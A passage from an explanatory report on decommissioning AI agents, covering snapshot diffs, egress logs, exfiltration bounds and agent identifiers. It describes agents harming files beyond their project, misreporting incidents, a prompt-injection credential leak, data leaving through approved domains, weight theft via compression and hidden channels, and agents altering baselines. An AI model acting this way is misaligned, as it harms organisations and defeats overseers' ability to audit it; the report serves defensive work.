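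The same rule suits retirement, because a useful agent leaves many intended changes, so its diff will rarely be empty. If *E* is the set of differences somebody can explain, the organisation has to investigate the rest of the diff, *D* \ *E*. It should also choose carefully which fields the comparison ignores. Ignoring the time a job last ran is usually harmless, but ignoring its next run time could hide a job that the agent rescheduled.

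### Making comparison cheap

Comparing full copies of every item is slow. A program can instead compare hashes, which are short strings calculated from each item's contents. With a modern hash function, two different items almost never have the same hash. Comparing hashes shows only that an item changed, so the organisation still needs a backup of the original to see what changed or to reverse the change.

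AIDE, a free file-checking program, compares files in this way. An example report in Red Hat's *Checking Integrity with AIDE* covers 147,173 files and lists one added, none removed and two changed.

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, reduces the number of comparisons. Each folder's hash is calculated from the hashes of everything inside it, so the top folder's hash covers the whole tree. If two snapshots have the same top hash, their contents match. If the top hashes differ, the program compares the hashes one level down and follows only the branches that differ.

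Suppose a million files are stored in three levels of folders, with 100 entries in each folder. To find one changed file, the program compares about 3 × 100 = 300 hashes instead of 1,000,000. It still has to read every file to calculate the hashes, unless the file system updates them whenever it writes, as ZFS does.

Databases need an extra step because their rows can change order without changing content. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes sorting each table's rows before hashing them. The hash covers the rows but not the table definitions, so it would not change if someone added a trigger, which is code that a database runs whenever certain data changes. *Git4Data* (2026) builds row-level comparison into the database itself, so the work required depends on how much has changed, not on the size of the tables.

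### What to record

An agent that works across a company can change many kinds of system, and each has its own blind spots.

| Kind of item | What to record | Easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Paths, contents, owners and access rights | Hidden files and folders outside the project |
| Databases | Rows, table definitions and stored code | Triggers |
| Cloud resources | Servers, storage and functions in every account | Regions the company does not normally use |
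| Permissions | Accounts, roles, keys and group members | Access gained by joining a group |
| Schedules | Jobs on servers, in databases and in cloud services | Jobs that run under another user's account |
| Hosted applications | Pages, settings, rules and connected apps | Anything the application does not export |

The items included in a snapshot determine whether a comparison detects new permissions. If an agent adds an account to a group that can already open the payroll folder, the account gains access but the folder's own access list stays the same. Comparing snapshots shows this change only if they include the group's members.

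### What an empty diff certifies

An empty diff shows no net change in the observed items between two snapshots, assuming that both recorded the items correctly and that each describes a single moment. If a program takes an hour to record a busy system, the snapshot may combine files from the start of the hour with a database from the end, a state the system was never in.

A diff can be empty even if the agent was active. Reading a file normally leaves its contents unchanged, so the diff cannot show whether the agent copied data out of the environment. Checking for that requires traffic logs.

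### Items outside the snapshot

Agents often change things in places that nobody thought to observe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 42% of the 207 reports that described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, the harm reached beyond the project folder to system files, users' other files or secrets. Public reports probably overrepresent dramatic cases, but they show that a snapshot of the project folder alone is too narrow.

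Developers commonly use Git, which tracks versions of code, to see what an agent changed. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git does not track files outside its repository or files the user has told it to ignore. Ignored files often contain sensitive data, such as passwords.

In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) show how much a Git diff can omit. They built a repair task with part of the progress stored in a database outside the repository, and saved the machine's state partway through. New agents then tried to finish the task from three starting points, five times from each, with the same budget. None succeeded from a clean start or with the saved Git diff applied, while four succeeded from a full snapshot of the machine. In the fifth snapshot run, the database was present but the agent overlooked a remaining step.

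The experiment tested whether agents could resume work, not cleanup after retirement. It still matters for retirement because it showed that a Git diff omits database state. The counts do not show how often this matters, because the researchers designed the task around the database. On another task, where the useful progress was in the repository, a Git diff was enough in all four runs. Graviet works for Daytona, the company whose sandboxes the experiment used.

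Even a snapshot made for a particular application can omit important state. Li, Yuksel and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEvolve*, had AI models write programs that judge from snapshots whether an agent has completed its task. They list what their snapshots show in five environments and where each falls short:

| Environment | What the snapshot shows | What it can miss or distort |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Paths, contents, folder structure and some metadata | Temporary backups and duplicates can appear as false differences |
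| PostgreSQL database | Table definitions and rows | Some kinds of database object and parts of large tables |
| Web browser | A record of the agent's actions and some browser state | Results that are not visible in the browser |
| Notion workspace | Pages, blocks, databases and rows | Linked views, and changes in how Notion exports its data |
| GitHub repository | Contents, history, and some issues and pull requests | Anything the available tools do not expose |

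Because of these gaps, Li and colleagues could not build a judging program for three of 21 PostgreSQL tasks. The snapshot did not adequately represent what counted as success in those tasks. An organisation looking for an agent's traces in the same places would have the same difficulty.

Agent software often makes its own snapshots, called checkpoints, so that an agent can recover from a failure. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 such systems and sorted them by what they restore:

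- Framework checkpoints, such as LangGraph's, contain messages, progress and pending steps.
- Workspace checkpoints, such as those of the coding agent Cline, contain project files.
- Machine checkpoints, such as those of the sandbox provider E2B, contain files, memory and running programs.

A framework checkpoint helps little in finding what an agent changed, since it describes the agent more than its surroundings. A machine checkpoint can reveal a program that is still running after someone has deleted its file. None of the three includes outside services such as mailboxes and payment systems, which stay unchanged when the agent's own state is rolled back.

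### Recording local and remote changes together

Planarian, a system for managing agents' state, extends recovery to some outside services. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, run the agent's local tools in a sandbox and send its calls to an outside service through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the service. A joint snapshot then takes five steps:

1. Wait for running tool calls to finish and block new ones.
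2. Freeze the programs in the sandbox.
3. Copy the sandbox's files and the memory of its programs, saving only what has changed where possible.
4. Record the current position in the proxy's log of calls.
5. Let the programs continue.

Before each database change, the proxy saves the affected rows. To roll back, Planarian uses the saved rows to undo the later calls in reverse order, then restores the sandbox. The proxy refuses any request that it cannot undo.

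Planarian therefore keeps a list of what the agent did to the outside database instead of copying the database. This can help when the agent is retired, because the list leaves out other people's changes. It also leaves out anything the agent did by another route, such as logging in to the database directly. A snapshot of the database would include both kinds of change.

In tests on system and database administration tasks, Planarian added 1–3% to completion time. The tests did not measure how completely a rollback removed an agent's effects. The prototype's proxy handles only SQL databases. Guo and colleagues also assume that nobody else changes the part of the service that the agent uses, which would rarely stay true for long in a company's accounting system.

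### A baseline taken too late

If an organisation takes its baseline after the agent has started work, the baseline will include the agent's earlier changes, and later comparisons will not list them. SUSE, which publishes a version of Linux, therefore tells administrators to create AIDE's baseline straight after installation, before connecting the computer to a network.

Routine maintenance can cause the same problem even if the original baseline was good. Administrators replace AIDE's baseline after checking legitimate changes such as software updates, because otherwise every report would list them again. If an administrator approves a long list without noticing an agent's job in it, later reports won't list the job. Automatic checkpoints can also expire. According to Wu and colleagues, the agent Hermes keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project by default, so after a year of work, the starting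 state would probably be gone.

An organisation can avoid both problems by storing the original baseline separately and comparing against it at retirement. If it never made a baseline, an old backup may serve instead. The organisation can also install the same software on a clean machine and compare the two, which reveals altered program files but provides no baseline for the organisation's own data.

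### Changes made by others

Pysklo and colleagues give each agent its own copy of the environment, so every difference between snapshots comes from that agent. In a company, employees and other programs change the same systems, so a diff covering a year includes their changes too, and the diff alone does not show who made each one.

Changes made by automatic processes can be mistaken for the agent's. In one VeriEvolve test, file-synchronisation software created a duplicate folder after the agent's final state was archived. The system treated the folder as the agent's error and revised its judging program to detect the duplicate. It then ran 15 more rounds before the researchers traced the cause and excluded the results.

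Other people's changes can also hide changes made by an agent. Suppose an agent raises a payment limit from €5,000 to €50,000, and an employee later notices and restores it. The limit will not appear in the diff, although the agent may have approved large payments while the higher limit was in force.

### Changes reversed before retirement

Two snapshots show only the net change between two moments, so they miss anything that happened and was undone between them. If an agent replaces a supplier's bank account number for ten minutes and a payment goes out in that time, both snapshots contain the correct number. Tracing what used the temporary number requires provenance records, which show what was derived from what.

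More frequent snapshots shorten the gaps but do not close them. Administrators typically run AIDE daily or weekly, so a change that lasts ten minutes will usually fall between two checks. A journal that records changes as they happen is better, and YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built for coding agents, keeps one. YoloFS keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, and by default takes a snapshot after every command. If the agent returns to an earlier snapshot, the journal still contains the steps the agent abandoned.

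YoloFS's journal also has gaps. If a command writes to a file and then overwrites the same part before finishing, the journal keeps only the final contents. When a user discards a session's changes, YoloFS clears the journal too, so an organisation that will want the history when it retires the agent has to copy the journal first.

### Harmful changes that look ordinary

A reviewer can accept a harmful change even when the diff lists it. Zhong and colleagues tested this with 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. In one task, the agent had to run a code-checking program that also deleted source files. They kept the projects to between 10 and 41 lines of code, which made the damage easier to notice. They also varied how easily the agent could have predicted the damage, using anything from a single readable script to a compiled program without source code.

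The researchers ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on each task, with and without YoloFS. Without it, the agent avoided the damage in only one task, where it decompiled the program and asked the user before running it. With YoloFS, the agent saw a list of changed files after each command and could undo the changes. It was not told to look for damage, but it noticed and reversed the harmful changes in eight of the 11 tasks.

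In the other three, it saw the changes and considered them normal:

- A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original.
- An installation script replaced the project's settings with default values.
- A program meant to fix the configuration reset it instead.

The three tasks ranged from a readable script to a compiled program, so the agent's mistakes seem to have depended more on how plausible the changes looked than on how well the command hid them. YoloFS had not yet applied the changes to the real files, so a user could still have rejected them. The study did not test whether users would have, because an automated program answered the agent's requests. A newer model might judge such changes better, but a list of changed files cannot show what the company wanted.

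When an agent is retired after a year of work, a reviewer may face thousands of differences, many in items with sensible names. Pysklo and colleagues' rule helps because each difference counts as unexplained until it matches an expected change. A reviewer who asks whether anyone requested a change is more likely to catch a deleted source folder than one who asks whether the change looks wrong.

### A snapshot tool the agent could alter

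An agent with enough access can change the snapshot as well as the system. The instructions that CentOS distributes with AIDE warn that an intruder could replace the program, its settings and its baseline if all three are on the compromised machine. Git has the same weakness, because it stores its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete or overwrite. An agent could also delete an old baseline without malice, while freeing disk space.

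SUSE recommends a second check that can run independently of the installed system. For example, an administrator can shut down the machine, attach its disk to another computer and compare the disk there with a baseline that the agent could never write to.

YoloFS enforces this separation while the agent works. Every command runs inside the file system, which blocks the agent from accepting its own changes or altering the access rules. This protection works only if all of the agent's disk access goes through the file system.

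The agent's own account is a poor substitute for a snapshot. Zhong and colleagues found that, among reports where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and made false statements about what had happened in 11%.

### Reversing the changes

Having found an agent's changes, an organisation may want to restore the first snapshot. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

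- Someone recorded the earlier state in full.
- The person or program doing the restoring already has permission to write it back.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Few agent systems come close to meeting these conditions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, reports that rollback is the rarest capability it examined and that reversing effects on outside systems is even rarer.

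Even when restoration is possible, it can destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then had someone else edit it, and tried three ways of removing the agent's edit. They used four versions of the file in each situation:

| Method | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole file | Erased the later edit, 4 of 4 | Erased the later edit, 4 of 4 |
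| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Left the file alone, 4 of 4 | Left the file alone, 4 of 4 |
| Three-way merge | Removed only the agent's edit, 4 of 4 | Left the file alone, 4 of 4 |

A three-way merge compares the original file, the agent's version and the current version to work out which changes belong to the agent. Where the edits overlap, a person has to decide.

The researchers found the same problem in a database. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and deleting the table returned the database to its original state. Comparing it with the baseline would have produced an empty diff even though the other person's row was gone. A clean-up should therefore aim to remove the unexplained differences, not to make the diff empty.

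These were small tests with one edit after another, so they do not show what happens when people are working during the restoration.

### Rebuilding from a known-good image

An organisation can erase a machine and reinstall everything instead of searching it for traces. CISA's *Rebuild Compromised Host CM0027*, a procedure from the US cyber security agency, tells responders to wipe affected systems securely and then reinstall from a verified clean image (a stored copy of the operating system and software).

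An organisation can certify more after a rebuild than after a diff. A diff supports claims only about the items observed, but wiping and rebuilding the machine lets the organisation claim that everything on it came from a list of known inputs. The wipe removes hidden files, settings nobody thought to record and any altered snapshot tools, without anyone having to find them.

A rebuilt environment is only as trustworthy as the inputs used to build it. *Rebuild from known-good inputs*, a page from an online programming course, advises taking every input from somewhere the attacker could not reach, and using the provider's original image instead of a snapshot of the old server. For a retired agent, this means using an image from before the agent started, or one it never had permission to change. Configuration files and deployment scripts are inputs too.

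Rebuilding a machine destroys everything on it, including logs that show what the agent did, files that employees saved there and legitimate changes to settings. The organisation can copy these first, but it needs to check whatever it copies back because the agent may have altered it. The organisation cannot reinstall its customer records from a software image, so it still has to compare and repair its data. A rebuild also has no effect on other machines or outside services.

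A cloud account is harder to wipe because many systems may share it. AWS's *Eradication*, part of its guide to security incidents, describes removing suspicious or unauthorised resources to return an account to a known safe state. Someone still has to find those resources, so comparing the account with a baseline remains useful.

A diff is usually enough for the planned retirement of an agent with limited permissions. Rebuilding the environment makes more sense if the agent had administrator rights and someone may have hijacked it, since the agent could have altered both the evidence and the tools for inspecting it.

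### The example agent's script and month-end job

The manufacturer's invoicing agent left behind an edited script and a month-end job. Whether the company finds both changes depends on what it compares:

| Method | Edited script | Month-end job |
|---|---|---|
| Git diff of the script's repository | Found | Missed, because the schedule is on the server |
| Server files and schedules, with a baseline from before the agent started | Found | Found |
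| The same items, with a baseline from the agent's third month | Found only if the edit came later | Found only if the agent added the job later |
| Rebuild of the server, with the current script copied from the repository | Returns with the copy | Removed, unless a deployment script creates it again |

Suppose the company has a full backup of the server from the day before the agent started. An employee compares the backup with the server on the Monday the agent is retired and finds 40 differences. Employees' change requests explain 38 of them, and the other two are the script and the job.

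Two other employees also corrected the script during the year, so restoring the old version would bring back the errors they fixed. The employee uses a three-way merge to remove the agent's lines and keep the corrections, then tests the result on old invoices. If the company keeps the agent's edit, the difference counts as explained once the edit has a named owner.

The employee also reads the job's code before deleting it. The job might raise a payment limit at the start of each run and restore it at the end. The diff would list the job but not the temporary change, and deleting the job would not reverse payments made while the limit was higher.

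After the clean-up, the employee takes a third snapshot from outside the server and compares it with the backup. If every remaining difference has an explanation, the company can certify that the server's files and schedules contained no unexplained net change at that time. The certificate is reliable only if the backup is complete, the agent could not alter it, and the 38 explanations are correct. It does not cover jobs that the agent may have created in the accounting database or a cloud account, which need separate snapshots.

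## What outbound traffic logs can rule out

An egress log records the traffic that left a controlled network or sandbox. It gives better evidence of whether an agent copied data out of a system than comparing snapshots, which cannot show this. If the log is complete, an organisation can use it to put an upper limit on how much data a retired agent sent out.

### How a sandbox produces the log

The organisation first cuts the agent's direct connection to the network, so all its traffic must go through a proxy. The proxy records every attempted connection and blocks those to destinations that are not on a permitted list.

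Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an optional sandbox that controls its shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) in this way. According to Anthropic's documentation, on Linux these commands run in a separate network space with no connection to the real network. They can reach outside networks only through a proxy outside the sandbox, and the list of permitted domains starts empty. A program that ignores the proxy usually cannot connect, even to a permitted destination.

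Traffic may leave a sandbox by several routes. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a design in which an agent's internet traffic goes through a firewall, its tool calls through a gateway, and its requests to the AI model through a separate proxy. An organisation using this design has to combine the records from all three.

A useful log entry records the time, the agent, the destination, the number of bytes sent and whether the proxy allowed the request. For example, an entry might show that the invoicing agent sent 6,200 bytes to the company's mail service at 10:02 on 14 March, and that the proxy allowed it.

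Products differ in what they record. NVIDIA's *Which AI agent sandbox logs every outbound network call an agent makes* (2026) lists the destination, port, calling program and decision among the details logged for each connection from an OpenShell sandbox, but not the number of bytes. Docker's network log summarises the requests to each destination. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* logs every request but saves the logs in a temporary folder, so an organisation that will need them when it retires an agent has to copy them to permanent storage.

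Refused connection attempts are also worth keeping in the log. A retired agent's sandbox should send nothing, so any new entry, allowed or refused, means that something is still running there.

### Flow records, DNS logs and full content

An organisation can also record traffic elsewhere on its network. Flow records summarise each connection. DNS logs list requests to translate names such as example.com into network addresses. Full content capture stores the traffic itself.

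| Record | What it shows | What it cannot show | Cost | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow records | Addresses, ports, times and bytes | Content, or which of several services at one address received it | Low | Who communicated with whom |
| DNS logs | Names that a program looked up, and when | Bytes sent, or connections made without a lookup | Low | Which services the organisation uses |
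| Full content capture | Everything sent and received, if the recorder can decrypt it | Data that the agent encrypted or disguised before sending | High | Passwords, personal data and business secrets |

An agent that opens 10,000 connections and transfers 5 GB a day would generate 365 MB of flow records a year, at 100 bytes per connection. Storing the full content of that traffic would take about 1.8 TB.

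Most web traffic is encrypted with TLS, so a proxy can record its content only by decrypting each connection and encrypting it again before passing it on. Claude Code's proxy does not do this by default, though an organisation can substitute its own proxy. Microsoft's *Control egress* describes a full traffic inspection setting for Azure sandboxes.

Decrypted content is the best evidence of what an agent sent, but an archive of it contains copies of the agent's passwords and customers' data, which the organisation then has to protect and eventually delete. A reasonable compromise is to keep flow records for the agent's whole life and decrypted content for a few weeks.

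### Routes that bypass the log

An upper limit calculated from a log is valid only if all outbound traffic passes through a point that records it (complete mediation). Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* sets the same requirement for sandboxes, which must account for every path by which untrusted code can communicate. If one route bypasses the log, any amount of data could have left that way. The organisation also has to trust that nobody altered the log, a problem the next section covers.

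A log of traffic from Claude Code's sandbox can be incomplete because the sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in web tools, local tool servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) run outside it. Depending on the settings, the agent may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox. Anthropic therefore advises users who want a single boundary to run the whole program in a container or virtual machine.

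Strong isolation may also keep out the organisation's own monitoring. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes this problem with Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine. Customers' security software could not monitor activity inside the machine, so administrators have to retrieve event logs afterwards.

Traffic to the model is easy to overlook because the agent cannot work without it. Anthropic says that isolation does not change what is sent to the model, including the user's prompts and the files Claude reads. An organisation that counts only the agent's web requests could miss a large share of the data that left.

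A permitted service can also relay data elsewhere. Anthropic describes a case, reported by an outsider, in which data left Cowork through an approved domain. The proxy allowed this because it was designed to check only the destination. Anthropic has since added further checks to the proxy, and now treats permitting a domain as permitting every function available there. It also warns that after a successful attack of this general kind, the log will contain only an authorised call.

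The destination in a log is the first recipient of the data, which may then pass it on. If the proxy does not decrypt traffic, even the first recipient may be uncertain, because the proxy relies on the name the program supplied. An organisation should therefore be cautious about certifying that an agent's data never reached a particular outsider.

### The volume bound

Outbound traffic logs support claims about how much data left more reliably than claims about where it went. If *V* bytes left in total, nobody can have received more than *V* bytes in the contents of that traffic. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell et al., 2026) applies this limit to data centres, where an adversary cannot steal more than 10 GB if only 10 GB leaves, whatever the method of attack. Relaying the data does not weaken the limit, because the data still has to leave once.

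Suppose an agent could read a 1 TB set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and a complete log shows that 200 MB left in three weeks. The share of the weights that can have left in uncompressed form is at most

200 MB / 1 TB = 0.02%.

A 40-byte key, however, would fit into the same traffic

200,000,000 / 40 = 5,000,000 times.

The log rules out the theft of the full weights but not of a key. An organisation can decide whether the bound is useful by comparing *V* with the size of the smallest item whose loss would matter. If that item is a key, replacing every key the agent could read is better than looking for proof that none leaked.

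Small leaks are a realistic concern. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt that resembled routine instructions. Claude sent out the contents of a credentials file in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only controls on the agent's environment would stop such a leak, because the request came from the user and appeared normal.

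*V* has to include all outbound data, even requests to fetch a web page, since each request sends some data. It also has to include the traffic from every agent that could read the same files. If 5,000 agents each sent 200 MB, the total would be 1 TB, enough to hold the full weights.

### Compressed data

The bound applies to the bytes sent, so the original data could have been larger if someone compressed it first. Rinberg and colleagues used language models to losslessly compress AI-generated text to about a tenth of its original size. At that rate, 200 MB could hold about 2 GB of text.

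A thief may be able to compress model weights further by accepting some damage. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a small 2024 model 16-fold and trained it further to repair the damage, which left its accuracy on a general knowledge test 1.6% lower. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the model's original training. They suggest a larger model might tolerate 160-fold compression, but they based this estimate on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not on how well the model performed.

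The 200 MB example still holds given these results. Compressing 1 TB of weights 100-fold leaves 10 GB, and 200 MB is 2% of that. A thief would need to compress the weights 5,000-fold to fit them all into 200 MB.

A few bytes can also be more useful to a recipient who already has a capable model. Rinberg and colleagues had a small model, Claude Haiku, generate ten yes-or-no questions about each problem, which a larger model, Claude Opus, answered. On the easier tests, Haiku then solved between 23% and 72% of the problems that it had failed but a larger model had solved. Much of this gain came from giving Haiku longer to think. On a set of school mathematics problems, it corrected 23.3% with answers from Opus and 19.1% when it answered its own questions. On a harder mathematics test, it did slightly better without Opus.

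The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ten bits can transfer much knowledge. Still, the volume bound limits the amount of information, not its value.

### Limits on outbound bandwidth

An organisation can also cap the rate at which data leaves a sandbox. The cap limits how much data could have left, even if the detailed log is lost. For example, a sandbox limited to 1 GB a day cannot send more than 21 GB in three weeks.

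Anthropic uses such limits to protect its models' weights. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) describes "preliminary" controls on the flow of data out of the environments that hold the weights. The company expected to eventually set the limits low enough that even a thief who had broken into its systems would struggle to finish stealing the weights before someone noticed. It also said it might later have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

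Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) still lists bandwidth controls among the main protections. It claims they make stealing multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect, not impossible. The 2025 document gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders cannot use it to calculate how long a theft would take.

Brown and colleagues provide a simple model of that race. If a theft takes *T* days and the defender has the same chance *p* of detecting it each day, the chance that the thief finishes undetected is

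(1 − *p*)^*T*.

For 1 TB of weights, a cap of 1 GB a day and a 1% daily chance of detection, this gives:

| Compression | Data to send | Days needed | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 TB | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 16-fold | 62.5 GB | 62.5 | 53% |
| 100-fold | 10 GB | 10 | 90% |

The assumptions favour the thief, who uses the full allowance every day without becoming more likely to be detected. Even so, the results show that a cap based on the uncompressed size of the weights could give far less protection than it seems to.

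A thief who cannot exceed the cap might try to hide data inside ordinary model responses. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes a check for this. A separate trusted server reruns the model on the same prompt with the same random seed and measures how likely each word in the response was. Unaltered responses vary slightly between machines, which leaves a little room for hidden data. For one 30-billion-parameter model, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the information the responses could otherwise carry.

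By their estimate, stealing a 1 TB model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The limit would protect keys less well, because at the same rate 200 MB of traffic could still hide up to 1 MB of data, enough for 25,000 keys of 40 bytes. The check also works only if the server can reproduce the model's output, so it would not cover most of an agent's other traffic, such as uploaded files.

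### Information in timing and choice of destination

Data can also leave without appearing in any message's contents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how someone could run another person's program without letting it leak data to the program's owner. He observed that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves "no indication".

Lampson identified three kinds of channel through which a program could leak data:

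- Storage, such as a file that the owner can read later.
- Legitimate channels, such as the bill for using the program, whose details could encode a message.
- Covert channels, which nobody intended for communication, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is.

An agent's permitted traffic is a legitimate channel in this sense, and its timing can serve as a covert one. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, describes a timing channel as one that carries information through when something happens rather than what happens. The choice of destination can also carry information, even if every message is empty.

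An organisation can add an allowance for these channels to its volume bound. If an agent makes *N* requests, chooses each time among *k* destinations, and waits for one of *d* distinguishable intervals beforehand, its choices carry at most

*N* × (log₂ *k* + log₂ *d*) / 8 bytes.

With 100,000 requests, 16 destinations and 16 intervals, each request carries 4 + 4 = 8 bits, or one byte, for a total of 100,000 bytes. This adds only 0.05% to the 200 MB in the earlier example, so the log still rules out the theft of the weights. But 100,000 bytes is enough for 2,500 keys. The number of intervals is hard to estimate because it depends on how precisely the recipient can measure time.

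Lampson showed that total isolation would prevent leaks but considered it impractical. He suggested limiting the capacity of covert channels as a less demanding alternative if some leakage is acceptable. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that closing the other channels adds little overhead, whereas closing covert ones seems to slow the system unreasonably. It is therefore realistic to certify an upper limit on how much a retired agent leaked, but not that it leaked nothing.

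### Defaults in current agent sandboxes

The list of permitted destinations affects how much an organisation can learn from its log, and the default list varies between products. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that Codex, the company's coding agent, has no internet access by default while it works in the cloud. Users can permit particular domains and restrict the agent to request types normally used for reading. Setup scripts have full internet access before the agent starts, so a log that begins with the agent's first action omits their traffic.

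OpenAI also turns network access off by default when Codex runs on a user's own computer. Docker describes a more permissive default policy, which blocks private networks but allows internet access. Under that policy, a log that recorded sizes would still show the most data the agent could have sent, but the data could have gone almost anywhere.

Users often change which domains an agent is allowed to reach. In Claude Code, for example, someone can approve a new domain for all future sessions by answering one prompt. The list of allowed domains on the day of retirement may differ from the list when the agent sent its data, so the organisation should keep dated copies of it with the log.

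### After the data has arrived

A log cannot retrieve copies or show what recipients did with them. A recipient may have forwarded the data, stored it in a backup or trained a model on it, and none of this passes through the sender's proxy. Brown and colleagues found that hidden marks in stolen model weights could help the owner identify a copy, but the owner would have to find that copy first.

The log can still help an organisation decide what to do next. It identifies the first recipients, whom the organisation can ask to delete the data. It also shows when the data left, which narrows down what the agent could have sent. The organisation can revoke a leaked key, but it cannot do the same for a customer's address or a business plan.

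### The example agent's email to the supplier

The invoicing agent emailed a supplier and agreed to shorter payment terms. The sandbox's log records that the agent sent 6,200 bytes to the company's mail service at 10:02 on 14 March. The log does not include the supplier's address or the email's text, because the proxy did not decrypt the connection.

An employee finds the rest in the mail server's log, which shows that the supplier's server accepted the message at 10:03, and in the agent's sent folder, which contains the text. The message was too small to contain the company's 2 MB supplier list, even compressed to a tenth of its size. It could have contained a password, so the employee reads the text to check for one, although reading would not reveal one that the agent had disguised.

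The employee then searches the mail server's log for other messages from the agent's account. If the log covers the whole year and the agent had no other way to send email, the company can certify that the agent sent this supplier only one email. If the server keeps logs for only 90 days, the certificate covers only those 90 days, and the March email may be missing.

The supplier may already have changed its invoices to match the new terms. The company writes to say that it has retired the agent and which terms it accepts, though contract law may still hold the company to what the agent agreed to. It also asks whether the supplier has forwarded the agent's email or acted on it.

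## Agent identifiers and activity records

An organisation can withdraw what an agent did only if it can tell the agent's actions from everyone else's. The manufacturer could search for the invoicing agent's emails only because the agent had its own mail account. If the agent had written from a clerk's mailbox, the mail server's log would have listed its emails under the clerk's name. The same is true of keys, payments and file changes.

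Decommissioning an AI agent requires an agent identifier, a unique label that ties actions to one agent instance and its responsible owner. It also requires an activity record, a log of the agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and delegations.

### Where the idea came from

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposed identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring as ways to learn who uses agents and for what. It noted that there was no way to tell when an agent had created a helper. The proposed identifier could be as simple as a header on each request to an outside service, and could link to an "agent card" describing the underlying model, the agent's goals and permissions, and the people and companies behind it.

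A companion paper, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), develops the identifier further and compares it to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one aircraft and not just its model. The identifier has one part for the AI system and another for the instance, which is roughly one user's chat session. Instances of the same system can behave differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one.

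Existing labels do not reliably identify an individual agent. An API token usually identifies a user or device, and only at one service. A user account does not distinguish between two agents that work for the same person. An agent can send a name with its requests, but any program can copy that name.

The most useful feature for retiring an agent is a link from each instance to the one that created it and to any it created. An administrator could follow these links from a retired agent to find the instances it created. But a user can avoid the link by pasting one session's history into a new session. The paper also leaves open how to label agents that people run on their own computers.

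An identifier is only useful if others can verify it. *IDs for AI Systems* considers three attacks: altering an identifier in transit, forging one in another company's name, and attaching a genuine one to a different agent. Encrypted connections address the first attack and digital signatures the second. Preventing the third requires a cryptographic link between the identifier and the agent's output. Without that link, a retired agent's record could include another program's actions. The paper recommends only limited experiments and advises investigators not to treat an identifier as conclusive evidence.

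Session-level identifiers are awkward for an agent that runs for a year. If the invoicing agent starts a new session for each invoice, it may have thousands of instances by the time it is retired. The company therefore needs one lasting identifier for the agent and another for each session.

### Standards work in 2025 and 2026

Standards bodies have not yet settled on a scheme for identifying agents. The SCIM record type for agents, proposed in 2025, is still a draft. Booth and colleagues ask which information an agent's identity must include, whether the identity should be fixed or change with each task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisations. NIST (2026) also invited comments until 2 April on auditing and non-repudiation (preventing a party from later denying its actions).

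Giving an agent a new identifier for each task makes it harder for outsiders to follow the agent from one service to another. But the organisation must then keep a table that matches each temporary identifier to the agent, even after the agent is retired, or it will be unable to interpret old logs.

A later NIST post, drawing on the public comments, describes many weaknesses in current practice as problems identity systems have had for decades. Agents that work across organisations are harder to cover, because a company can require identifiers inside its own systems but cannot make a supplier's software record them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure on which controls depend.

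### How many agents have their own identity

Most organisations do not give every agent its own identity. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey described in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), 36% of organisations reported assigning agents a dedicated identity, 43% reported using shared accounts and 31% reported letting agents act under a person's identity. These answers overlap because many organisations use several methods.

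Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026) gives a lower figure. In a survey of 900 technology leaders in the US and UK, published in November, 17% gave each agent its own identity. The two results are compatible, since a company that gives only some agents their own identity would count towards the 36% but not the 17%.

Both surveys have commercial sponsors. Gravitee, which sponsored one, sells agent management software. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the other and helped write its questions, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human actions*. That headline overstates the result, because the 68% who could not "very clearly" distinguish agent actions from human ones may include organisations that could do so fairly well. Baron also reports that 69% agreed,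 at least somewhat, that they could trace an agent's action to its context or to whoever initiated it.

### Actions under a person's account

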